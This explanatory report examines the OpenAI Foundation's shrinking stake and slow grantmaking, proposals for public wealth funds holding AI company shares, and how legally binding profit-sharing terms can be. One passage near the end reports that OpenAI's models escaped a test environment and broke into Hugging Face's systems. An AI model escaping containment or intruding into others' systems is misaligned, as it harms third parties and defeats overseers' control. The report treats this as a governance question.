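OpenAI has not published a current percentage, and the true one could be somewhat different. In February it said that the Foundation's stake was worth "over $180 billion", which could be as little as 21 percent of $852 billion. Shares issued to employees or used to buy other companies would also dilute the stake. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of the March round was conditional, and without that money the Foundation would hold about 23 percent. An ownership table that circulated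 in April gives the Foundation 2.6 billion shares, but according to The VC Corner the table is labeled "estimated/reconstructed" and is not an official disclosure, so it is poor evidence for a more exact figure.

The Foundation's stake has gained value because the share price has roughly doubled, even though the stake is now a smaller percentage of the company. The price would have to grow by about 12 percent a year from now to reach ten times its October 2025 level by the warrant's expiry. Each time OpenAI issues shares, the company value required for the warrant to pay goes up. There are now about 18 percent more shares than in October 2025, so a tenfold price would mean a company value of about $5.9 trillion instead of $5 trillion.

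Further rounds will reduce the Foundation's share of any AGI windfall. In late October, OpenAI was trying to raise about $20 billion, having cut its target by $10 billion after some investors reduced their commitments, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). Raising that much at a $1.25 trillion valuation would reduce the Foundation's stake by less than half a percentage point. Three more rounds as dilutive as the one in March would reduce it to about 14 percent. With *C* at $1 trillion, the Foundation would then get $1.4 trillion from its shares in a $10 trillion company, instead of $2.6 trillion. New investors would also have diluted the nonprofit's claim under the old structure, but any returns above their caps would eventually have gone to the nonprofit.

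OpenAI's proposal to give the US government 5 percent of the company might also reduce the OpenAI Foundation's stake. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not said whether it would issue new shares or transfer existing ones, possibly including the Foundation's. If all the shares came from the Foundation, its stake would fall from about 22 percent to 17 percent, and the other shareholders' stakes would not change.

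### Assets and grants

At the end of 2025, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion of OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion of share rights, according to a tax filing that the New York Times obtained. The total of $167 billion made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University, the Lilly Endowment and the Gates Foundation. Unlike those organisations, which hold many kinds of investments, the Foundation depends on one unlisted company for nearly all of its wealth.

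The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or roughly 0.02 percent of its year-end assets. The comparison is a little unfair because it held its new shares for only the last two months of the year. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网.

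The Foundation made its largest promise at the time of the restructuring, when it committed $25 billion to health and curing diseases, and to technical work on "AI resilience", which means helping society withstand the risks of AI. At $1 billion a year, keeping that promise would take 25 years. The Foundation has since added jobs and support for communities to its areas of work.

A private foundation in the United States must generally spend about 5 percent of its assets each year, which on $200 billion would be $10 billion. The OpenAI Foundation doesn't have to, because it is legally a public charity despite its name. Aprill explains why it still qualifies in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* The nonprofit also filed its 2024 tax return, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, on the form for charities other than private foundations. Private foundations and their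 insiders generally can't together hold more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock, so the Foundation could be forced to sell shares if it became a private foundation.

Not For Private Gain considers the planned spending surprisingly slow for an organisation whose leaders expect AGI so soon. The Foundation made its first full-time hires nearly five months after the restructuring and had no chief executive by September 2026. But Not For Private Gain praises some of the people the Foundation chose, including OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba for AI resilience and the grantmaker Jacob Trefethen for life sciences.

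The slow pace of spending weakens the case for the new structure, even though a new charity can waste money if it expands too quickly and $1 billion is already a lot to distribute well in a year. The nonprofit gave up most of its claim on extreme profits partly to have money sooner, and so far it plans to use about half a percent of that money each year.

A charity that holds shares in a company may also pay for things the company would otherwise have paid for itself. In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft also joined, but apparently with company money. If OpenAI Group would otherwise have made the same donation, each dollar the Foundation spends saves the Group a dollar, about 78 cents of which belongs to the other shareholders.

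### Companies that charities already own

Charities have long owned businesses. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk with a little over a quarter of its share capital and about three-quarters of the votes, a combination that resembles OpenAI's new structure. Owning so much of one company is risky. When Novo Nordisk's share price fell by more than half between mid-2024 and the end of 2025, the foundation's wealth fell too.

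At the clothing company Patagonia, a trust holds 2 percent of the shares and all the votes. A nonprofit called the Holdfast Collective holds the other 98 percent, so all the profits that Patagonia distributes go to charitable causes. A nonprofit also owns all of the petition website Change.org. When an OpenAI employee compared OpenAI's new structure with both companies, Mowshowitz objected that their charities own nearly everything, while OpenAI's owns about a quarter.

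The difference comes mainly from the need for capital. Patagonia can fund its growth from clothing sales, so its owners do not have to offer outsiders a large share of the profits. OpenAI has raised far more from investors than from donors. An AGI developer that wanted Patagonia's structure would need either enough income to pay for its computing or lenders willing to provide tens of billions of dollars without receiving shares.

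### Anthropic's trust and its founders' pledges

Anthropic separates control from profit more completely than OpenAI does. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of Anthropic's directors, but it would receive nothing if Anthropic built AGI and earned trillions of dollars. The trust could choose directors who favoured large donations, although those directors would still have to consider the stockholders' interests.

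Any automatic sharing at Anthropic therefore depends on the people who own its shares. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that all the co-founders had pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth. He added that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company had promised to match those donations.

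If the founders together owned 10 percent of Anthropic and fulfilled these pledges entirely in shares, charities would receive 8 percent of the company. That is well below the OpenAI Foundation's 22 percent, but it would not dilute outside investors, because the founders would be giving away existing shares. The company's matching donations, however, would dilute all shareholders if it matched an employee's gift with an equal number of new shares.

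An employee who has transferred shares to a charity can't take them back, even if the price later rises a hundredfold, but a founder who has only announced plans to give still owns the shares and can postpone the gift or change the recipient. Founders also choose the causes themselves, which could make their rivals less willing to accept them building artificial general intelligence first.

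## Public wealth funds and government stakes

A public wealth fund would own shares in AI companies on behalf of a whole country and spend the returns on public services or pay them directly to citizens, whereas a founder or charity that owns such shares can choose which causes receive the money. More than 60 countries already have public wealth funds, usually called sovereign wealth funds, according to The Fulcrum. Several proposals since 2021 would create one in the United States that owns shares in AI companies.

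### How a fund gets shares and spends the returns

A company can give shares to a fund, the fund can buy them, or the government can collect a tax in stock. A gift costs taxpayers nothing, but the company decides how much to offer. Buying 5 percent of OpenAI at its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion would cost $42.6 billion. If the government borrowed that money at 4 percent interest, the public would gain only if the stake returned more than $1.7 billion a year. A tax in stock requires a law, but not public money or the company's consent.

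Once it has the shares, the fund can collect dividends or sell a few shares each year. A fund that owned only AI developers' shares might receive no dividends for years and would have to sell shares to pay anyone.

Alaska and Norway built their funds from oil money. Alaska amended its constitution in 1976 to create the Alaska Permanent Fund. The fund was the idea of its governor, Jay Hammond, who believed the oil wealth belonged equally to all residents, according to Scientific American's *The Case for ‘Universal Property’*. At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties go into the fund, and the legislature cannot spend the principal. The legislature can withdraw about 5 percent of the fund's average value over five years, which it divides between the state budget and an equal payment to each resident. That payment was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

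Norway's fund holds $2.1 trillion and makes no direct payments to citizens. Its money goes into the national budget, under a guideline that the government should spend, over time, no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, estimated at 3 percent a year. The Fulcrum reports that the fund now provides more of the budget than oil profits do. The fund invests only abroad, so the government does not use it to buy companies that the government regulates at home.

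Both funds are large for their populations. Alaska's holds about $120,000 per resident and Norway's about $375,000, while a 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth about $125 per American.

### Altman's yearly tax in shares

Altman (2021) proposed an American Equity Fund in the essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, companies above a certain size would pay the fund 2.5 percent of their market value in shares, and owners of private land would pay it 2.5 percent of the land's value in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly payment from the fund in dollars and shares.

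Altman valued American companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion. He assumed that both values would double in ten years and that the tax would reduce them by 15 percent, leaving a total of $136 trillion. A 2.5 percent tax on that would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or about $13,500 for each of 250 million adults. More than a third of the money would come from land. The tax would apply to large companies of every kind, so the public would gain even if most of the profit from AI went to the businesses that use it.

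Companies would probably pay by issuing new shares. Existing holders would keep 97.5 percent of their fraction of the company each year, leaving them with 78 percent of their original fraction after ten years and half after about 27 years. Altman therefore wanted the rate to be much lower than the average growth of companies. If a company's value grew by 7 percent a year, the value of an existing shareholder's stake would still grow by about 4.3 percent a year.

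Altman suggested scaling the tax by the share of a company's revenue that comes from America, to stop companies from moving abroad. A large private company could defer the tax for a limited number of years until it went public, or eventually pay in cash. He saw a larger problem, which he did not solve: the tax would encourage companies to pay money out to shareholders instead of reinvesting it. For example, a company worth $1 trillion that paid out $100 billion would cut its later tax by $2.5 billion a year.

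The full rate would apply only after the economy had grown by 50 percent from the time the law passed. Growth of that size had most recently taken 13 years, but Altman expected AI to make it much faster. He also wanted a constitutional amendment to limit the rate, so that voters could not keep raising their own payments. Congress has not adopted the plan.

### OpenAI's paper and the 5 percent offer

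OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* returned to the idea in April 2026, as one of 20 proposals that the company called "early and exploratory". It proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth driven by AI, in a passage quoted by Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The fund could hold long-term investments in AI companies and in the businesses that adopt their products, and pay the returns directly to citizens. Another proposal would shift taxes towards capital and gains from AI, according to OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*.

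The paper left it to "policymakers and AI companies" to decide where the fund's first assets would come from, and did not commit OpenAI to contributing anything. Gardels suggests Altman's 2.5 percent tax as the source. By June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses to the paper and had stopped accepting new ones.

In private talks with White House officials that had lasted more than a year, OpenAI proposed donating between 1 and 5 percent of its equity to start the fund, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Altman suggested that every leading AI company do the same, according to a Financial Times report described in the blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*.

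President Trump said in early June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but Anthropic was not taking part, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). However, Anthropic has proposed "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI", and the official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* quotes that phrase in support of a much larger levy.

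Neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have announced an agreement by early December 2026. Open questions include whether the government could vote the shares, when it could sell them, and whether later funding rounds would dilute its stake.

### The Sanders bill

Bernie Sanders, a left-wing US senator from Vermont, released the text of a bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June 2026. It would make each large AI company issue new shares until the Treasury held half of every class of its stock. A company with one billion shares would issue another billion, which would halve every existing shareholder's stake. The OpenAI Foundation's stake would drop from about 22 percent to about 11 percent.

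The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million of yearly revenue from AI data centres, chips and other computing equipment for AI, advanced robots, or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. It would therefore cover NVIDIA, which a Windfall Clause signed only by model developers would not. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business within 90 days.

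The government's half would never shrink, even though Sanders calls the levy a one-time tax. Whenever a company issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to issue the same number to the fund. Suppose OpenAI had paid the tax before its March 2026 funding round, and the new investors still received 14.3 percent of the company. Ordinary dilution would have reduced the stakes of the fund and the earlier private shareholders from 50 percent to 42.8 percent each. Under the bill, the fund would have stayed at 50 percent and the earlier private shareholders would have fallen to 35.7 percent. They would have lost twice as much of their holding, which matters a great deal in an industry that needs so much capital.

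The threshold is also abrupt. A company worth $5 billion with $199 million of AI revenue would owe nothing, but if it had $201 million, its shareholders would lose half the company. The Windfall Clause's brackets avoid such a jump.

Sanders's Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the shares would be worth $7 trillion, which implies that the companies together are worth $14 trillion. The bill would let Congress spend 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, which is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person. Sanders also wants the fund to pay for health care, education and housing, but $1,000 payments would use up nearly all of the $350 billion. Alaska's $1,000 payment uses only about a sixth of what its legislature can withdraw from its fund.

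Finding cash for payouts would be even harder, because under the bill no payout may require the fund to sell its shares. If AI companies paid dividends of 1 percent of their value, the fund would collect $70 billion a year, or about $205 per person. The fund's managers could still choose to sell shares, or they could use the government's votes to demand higher dividends, but higher dividends would leave the companies less to spend on research and safety.

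Congress had not passed the bill by December 2026, and Republicans, who controlled both chambers, were unlikely to support it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though Sanders could introduce it again. Some form of public stake has wider support. According to Tom's Hardware, Vice President JD Vance said that Trump favoured giving the American people a stake in AI companies.

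### What each stake would pay

The table uses OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, a US population of 342 million and a fund that pays out 4 percent of its value each year. The lower half assumes that OpenAI's value rises 20-fold, to about $17 trillion, and that the fund keeps its full percentage stake.

| | 5 percent of OpenAI | 50 percent of OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value today | $42.6 billion | $426 billion |
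| Value per resident | $125 | $1,250 |
| Yearly payment per resident | $5 | $50 |
| Value after 20-fold growth | $852 billion | $8.5 trillion |
| Value per resident after growth | $2,490 | $24,900 |
| Yearly payment per resident after growth | $100 | $1,000 |

A donated stake would probably pay less than the table suggests. If new shares reduced the fund's percentage stake by 40 percent, the $100 would become $60. If the growth took 15 years and the fund sold 4 percent of its shares each year to make its payments, it would have 54 percent of them left.

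If every company covered by the Sanders bill made a similar gift of 5 percent, the fund would start with $700 billion and could pay about $82 per person each year. Paying every resident $12,000 a year at the same payout rate would require a fund of about $103 trillion, more than seven times the current combined value of those companies. A public wealth fund could replace wages only if AI made companies far more valuable than they are now, or if the fund owned much more than AI companies.

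### Shares or a tax on profits

Altman prefers shares because companies can disguise profits, postpone them or move them offshore. Sanders also favors shares, and in a speech quoted by Thomson Reuters he called the stock "far more valuable" than the profits. Shares can also have value before a company makes a profit. A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would have been worth $25 billion in October 2025 and, after dilution, about $53 billion in November 2026, while a profits tax would have raised little or nothing because the company was still losing money.

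Once a company is profitable, a government stake and a tax on profits raise money in similar ways. The federal government already takes 21 percent of a company's taxable profit, somewhat as if it held a nonvoting stake. That leaves $79 of each $100 in profit. If the company pays all of it out to shareholders, a 5 percent shareholder receives $3.95 and a 50 percent shareholder receives $39.50. A 5 percent government stake therefore raises about as much as a 4-point increase in the tax rate, and a 50 percent stake raises about as much as an increase from 21 to 60.5 percent.

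A government with a stake in a company keeps its claim on profits moved to a foreign subsidiary, because the parent company still owns the subsidiary. A stake is also harder for a later Congress to abandon than a tax rate is to lower, because Congress would have to visibly give away or sell public property. However, a stake covers only the companies that gave or owed shares, while a general profits tax also covers other businesses that make money from AI.

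Shares also expose the public to market risk. Futurism objects that OpenAI's fund would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts, when the government could expand unemployment insurance instead. Sanders's office answers that AI companies would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would lose no money, since it would have paid nothing for the shares, but the payments people had come to expect would shrink.

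How quickly payments shrank would depend on the spending rule. The Sanders bill averages the fund's monthly values over one year, so if share prices halved and stayed low, payments would halve within about a year. With a five-year average, they would fall by only about 10 percent of their original level each year. Holding many kinds of companies, as OpenAI suggests, would reduce the risk further, though a fund that began with donated AI shares would first have to sell some of them.

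### Gifts and political favour

*OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that Altman made the offer partly to win favour with the Trump administration, and that 5 percent would fall far short of covering the damage if AI were as disruptive as its makers predict. The federal government buys AI systems, investigates their makers and decides which safety rules they must follow, so OpenAI has much to gain from the government's goodwill. If the gift diluted every shareholder equally, government decisions that raised OpenAI's value by 5.3 percent would make up for their loss.

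OpenAI can reply that its shareholders would give up wealth and that the public would still own the shares under later administrations. The gift would also be less of a private bargain if other companies contributed. But those companies might worry about how officials would treat them if they refused, and a donation made under that pressure would be close to a tax that Congress never approved. A law that set the same percentage for every company would remove most opportunities to trade shares for favours, because no company could offer more or less in exchange for a government decision.

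The stake could influence officials even if nobody intended it to. Abdullahi raises the conflict between owning part of a company and regulating it. Suppose a safety rule reduced OpenAI's value by 10 percent, or $85 billion. A fund with 5 percent would lose $4.3 billion, and one with half the company would lose $42.6 billion. Governments already lose tax revenue when they restrict a profitable industry, but the fund's loss would show immediately in the share price. Voters who received payments from the fund might then blame the regulator. Prospect also treats responsible regulation of a field the government has invested in as an unsolved problem.

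### Whether the government should vote

Sanders regards control as a main benefit of ownership. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that the government could use its votes and board seats to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would appoint a seven-member commission, with the Senate's approval, from lists supplied by congressional leaders. No more than four members could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for misconduct, neglect or inefficiency.

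The commission would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its representatives on company boards could put these goals ahead of the shareholders' financial interests, and nobody could sue them for doing so. This would give them much more freedom than the directors of a public benefit corporation, who must balance shareholders' financial interests against other goals. With exactly half the votes, the government could usually block a proposal but would need other shareholders' votes to pass one.

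Critics doubt that so few people should have so much power. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* calls the commission's influence "sweeping". Americans had a similar argument in the 1930s about the reserves of Social Security, the public pension system. Even many supporters of the New Deal feared putting so much money under political control, according to the Hoover Institution. Congress restricted the reserves to special government bonds, which kept them out of company shares, and within four years it had largely given up on building a large reserve.

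The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, adds that representatives with the same goals would probably vote the same way at competing companies. American antitrust law bars a person from serving as a director of two competitors for this reason. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors' conduct, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce the ban.

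Some coordination between developers might be the main benefit of public stakes in AGI. An owner with half of every leading developer gains little when one beats another, so it has less reason than a private investor to tolerate a dangerous race. If the commission's representatives at two developers both voted to delay a risky system, they would promote public safety but might also break the bill's rule. The law would be clearer if it specified which safety agreements the commission may arrange.

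A fund could instead hold shares without votes, like the Class N shares that Anthropic's business partners own. The government would then have less power over the companies, but also less protection if managers overpaid themselves or bought computing power from another shareholder at inflated prices, because the fund could object only through the courts.

### The Constitution and companies that leave

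The Sanders bill describes its levy as an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity". The label matters because the US Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax other than an income tax among the states by population. That would be unworkable for a tax on AI companies, since a state with few AI shareholders would owe as much per resident as California. An excise tax only has to follow the same rules throughout the country.

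Opponents could argue that a levy based on ownership, rather than on a sale or income, is a direct tax on property regardless of its label in the bill. They could also invoke the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Courts rarely accept that argument against a tax, but this levy would be unusual in giving the government half the votes in a company. No close precedent settles either question. If a court required compensation, the government would have to pay about $7 trillion for the shares, and the financial case for the bill would largely disappear. A voluntary donation would avoid both problems.

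Companies might also leave the country before they had to pay. The bill would still treat a company as American after a foreign takeover if its former shareholders owned more than half of the new parent. The same would apply if its managers remained mainly in the United States, along with at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income. It would exempt companies with substantial business in their new home country.

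These rules would make it hard for an established developer to escape by changing its legal address. They would do less to stop founders from starting new companies abroad. A founder could choose London or Singapore, and investors might prefer that to an American company that would owe half its stock soon after it succeeded. Altman's 2.5 percent a year would give founders less reason to go abroad, and a revenue test would apply wherever the company had its headquarters. But the US government might struggle to make a foreign company issue shares to it, so it would probably need the power to collect cash or restrict sales instead.

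### People outside the United States

The Sanders bill bases its case for public ownership on the claim that AI gets its value from "humanity's collective intelligence", including books, songs and computer code. People all over the world produced that work, but the bill would pay only people in the United States. Altman's plan is narrower because it would exclude residents who are not citizens. OpenAI's paper also focuses on Americans, although it acknowledges that solutions "must ultimately be global", as The Decoder reports.

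The practical defence of paying only Americans is that Congress answers to American voters, and that other governments can tax AI companies' sales in their own countries. Such taxes help a large, rich market much more than a poor country whose workers lose export jobs to AI and whose people buy few AI products. Including everyone would make the payments tiny, at least for now. If 5 percent of OpenAI were divided among the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, each would get a one-time payment worth about $5.

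## What makes these terms hold or lets them be changed

A company that promises to share its AGI profits may have to keep the promise decades later, when breaking it would save hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's return caps and its AGI clause each lasted less than seven years. In both cases, the people with the power to change the terms agreed to do so, and no court struck them down.

### Who can enforce a term and who can change it

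| Legal form | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract | The parties, and outsiders if the contract gives them that right | The parties together |
| Company charter | Stockholders | The board and a majority of stockholder votes, plus any class of shares with a veto |
| Charitable purpose | The state attorney general and the charity's own directors | The charity's board, within limits that the attorney general and the courts can enforce |
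| Agreement with an attorney general | The attorney general and the company | The two of them together |
| Statute | The government, and anyone the statute allows to sue | The legislature |

OpenAI's caps were part of a contract with its investors. A contract can be very detailed, but the parties can cancel it if they all agree. American courts also generally won't enforce a promise unless the recipient gives something in return, called consideration, though they are more lenient when a charity has already relied on a pledge. Companies that make pledges to one another avoid this problem because each gives its promise in exchange for the others'.

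A company charter, which Delaware calls a certificate of incorporation, also binds future directors and stockholders. The OpenAI Charter, despite its name, is not a certificate of incorporation. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that this promise doesn't legally bind OpenAI Group because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation.

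A nonprofit must use its assets for its stated purpose, but the people it is supposed to benefit usually can't sue if it doesn't. In Delaware the attorney general represents them. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), so an official elected by a state of about a million people represents everyone in the world. The charitable purpose protects whatever the nonprofit owns at the time, but doesn't stop it from exchanging one asset for another at a fair price, as OpenAI's nonprofit did when it gave up its right to profits above the caps.

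A company can't waive a statute, although it can lobby for a weaker one. It may also promise less once a law makes its promises enforceable. California's AI safety law lets the state fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking the developer's own published safety framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published a new framework to comply with that law and with European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the company's older, voluntary framework. For example, OpenAI had committed to working with outside evaluators, but under the new framework it "may solicit and obtain input". A law that made voluntary profit-sharing pledges enforceable could likewise lead companies to pledge less.

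### Whether directors may give so much away

Directors are supposed to manage an ordinary company for its stockholders, so a stockholder might ask a court to block a windfall pledge. Such lawsuits rarely succeed, because under the business judgment rule Delaware courts presume that directors were well informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed their decision would benefit the company. A stockholder has to overcome that presumption, for example by showing that most of the directors had a personal interest in the outcome. Otherwise, the stockholder has to prove waste, meaning that the company received so little in return that no sensible person would have agreed to the deal.

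Delaware law expressly lets companies give to charity, and its courts require the gifts to be reasonable. In *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* (1969), the court used the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts as a guide to what is reasonable. The most famous dispute concerned Occidental Petroleum, an oil company that agreed to spend about $85 million on a museum for the art collection of its chairman, Armand Hammer. In *Sullivan v. Hammer* (1990), the Delaware Court of Chancery approved a settlement that let the museum go ahead. The judge plainly disliked the project but thought the stockholders' case was weak. The state's supreme court upheld the settlement the next year. No court held a full trial on the gift because the case settled, but the outcome shows how much freedom directors have.

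Even so, a payment of several hundred billion dollars would be hard to defend as an ordinary corporate gift. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge a windfall pledge by its expected cost when the company signs it. That cost is low because a windfall is unlikely, and the company gains goodwill in return. This fits how courts usually review directors' decisions, based on what the directors knew at the time. If the windfall arrives, the company already owes the payment as a debt, so it no longer needs approval as a gift.

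The argument weakens as success becomes more likely, because the pledge's expected cost rises. The original estimate was $649 million, but for OpenAI today the cost could be about $122 billion, nearly a tenth of the company's value. Directors could hardly justify giving up that much for goodwill alone. The pledge would roughly pay for itself if, for instance, it reduced the chance of a government taking half the company by 20 percentage points.

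A pledge that a company signed in 2019, when it cost little, should therefore hold up, while one signed shortly before AGI may not. Enlarging a small early pledge later carries the same risk, because the directors are then making a new decision at a new price. If every stockholder agrees, none is left to challenge the pledge, but that is realistic only while a company has a few owners. A founder who wants a large pledge could also write it into the company's charter at the start, so that later investors know about it when they buy their shares.

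Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom, because they don't need to show that a gift will eventually make money for stockholders. The board decides how to weigh the public's interests against the stockholders' interests (Claims Journal, 2026). Delaware law protects that decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and reached a result that a person of sound judgment could approve. They still have to consider the stockholders' financial interests, so a late promise of half of all profits would remain open to challenge. A later board could also use the same freedom to give almost nothing.

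Conflicts of interest could cause more trouble than the size of the gift. Occidental had a committee of outside directors review the museum gift because Hammer had an obvious interest in it. A chief executive who controlled the charity receiving a windfall would raise the same concern.

### Microsoft's veto

Microsoft obtained approval rights in 2019 that amounted to a veto. "Major Decisions" needed the consent of investors who had contributed more than half of the money, and Microsoft had contributed most of it. According to GeekWire, these decisions included changes of structure, any merger or dissolution, and payments to the partners. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, and one of its executives testified that it had "zero voting rights", but OpenAI couldn't complete the 2025 restructuring without Microsoft's consent.

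The caps limited Microsoft's own returns, so it had no reason to use its veto to keep them. It bargained instead over what it would receive for its consent. Microsoft and OpenAI signed a preliminary agreement on 11 September 2025 and gave themselves 45 days to settle the terms. SoftBank's year-end deadline added to the pressure on OpenAI.

Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. A low valuation suited Microsoft because its claim was capped, and a capped claim is a larger share of a less valuable company. If that claim was worth the full $92 billion of its original caps, it came to 52 percent of OpenAI at $177 billion, 26 percent at $353 billion and 18 percent at $500 billion, the valuation when the deal closed. The preliminary agreement gave Microsoft 32.5 percent, which SoftBank's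 investment then diluted to 27 percent.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, so they could have challenged OpenAI's restructuring in court. Kathy Jennings of Delaware began a review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to examine the finances. A year later, she and Rob Bonta of California agreed not to object if OpenAI met about 20 conditions.

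The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is an agreement between the state and OpenAI's nonprofit. It has no expiry date, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. A court in San Francisco would hear any dispute.

It mainly covers control. The OpenAI Foundation holds Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. Anthropic also has shares called Class N, but the two are unrelated. The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or, with some exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors. The Group must also give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and AI models the Foundation reasonably needs. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

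However, the Foundation's board may give up its Class N shares. It must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the Group or a material reduction in Class N rights. The attorney general can use that time to hire experts, at the Foundation's expense, and to go to court, but has no veto under the agreement.

The protection for the Foundation's money is much weaker. The agreement has no profit-sharing formula and sets no minimum for the Foundation's stake in the Group. It doesn't mention the 26 percent, the warrant or the promise of $25 billion in grants, and one clause rules out any other understandings between the parties on the subject. Bonta accepted the deal partly on OpenAI's assurance that the exchange was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. General charity law still covers the Foundation's shares, so its directors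 couldn't simply give them to investors. But nothing in the agreement stops later funding rounds from diluting those shares.

The table gives the main conditions and the public evidence about them as of September 2026.

| Condition | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The Foundation appoints the Group's directors | It still holds this power |
| On safety and security, the Group's directors consider only the mission | The rule is in the Group's certificate; advocates question whether directors follow it |
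| The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release | Its chair testified that it had formally requested two delays and met no resistance |
| By late October 2026, a second director serves only on the Foundation's board | The Foundation appointed one in September |
| Most of the Group's directors are independent | Only Altman works for the company, but several others have business ties to it |
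| The Group supplies the Foundation with staff and resources | The contract is secret, and no staff are known to work on overseeing the Group |
| The Group reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | It had not yet published its first report, due around the end of October |

Most of this evidence comes from Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring. It rated OpenAI compliant on five of 20 conditions, presumed compliant on eight and potentially noncompliant on three, with the other four partly met, uncertain or not yet due. It had to presume compliance so often because OpenAI has published so little. For example, the safety committee's right to approve the Group's actions depends on a contract that outsiders haven't seen.

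The most serious doubt concerns a security failure OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". It isn't public whether the safety committee knew. People can make bad safety decisions without thinking about money, so the incident doesn't prove that anyone broke the agreement. For the same reason, a rule about what directors may consider is hard to enforce, while it is much easier to tell whether a company has made a payment.

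Members of the OpenAI Foundation's board must be available to meet the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from OpenAI Group every quarter. Not For Private Gain suggests that these meetings, together with specific conditions the attorneys general can check, could lead to more oversight in practice, even though the nonprofit now controls less of the business.

### Directors on both boards

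When the OpenAI Foundation exercises a right against OpenAI Group, nearly the same people decide for both sides. In early September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the Group's board. Later that month, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, to its own board only. He attends the Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

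The appointment meets Delaware's condition that two directors serve only the Foundation. California's version requires "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides the safety committee's chair. Taken literally, "current" might mean someone already on the board in October 2025, but a newcomer probably serves the purpose better, so the wording is unlikely to matter.

It matters more that nine directors can outvote two. If the Group asked the Foundation to accept a smaller warrant to make a share offering easier, directors on both boards would owe loyalty to both sides. They must take yearly training on these duties, but it doesn't remove the conflict. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten directors in early September had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.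 The two directors who joined in July lead businesses that are OpenAI customers. The Group's own board decides whether such ties affect a director's independence.

Other stockholders also have some power over the directors. With two-thirds of the votes, they can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months. If each share has one vote, stockholders other than the Foundation needed 90 percent of their own votes to reach two-thirds when the Foundation held 26 percent of the Group. They need 86 percent now that the Foundation holds about 22 percent, and will need 78 percent if its stake falls to 14 percent. The Foundation would choose the replacements, but directors may be more careful not to upset investors who can dismiss them.

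### What a share listing could change

Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the safety committee's rights will survive the share listing planned for 2027. A listing would not end them automatically, but banks and large investors might ask for changes, and the Foundation's board could agree to some after notifying the attorneys general.

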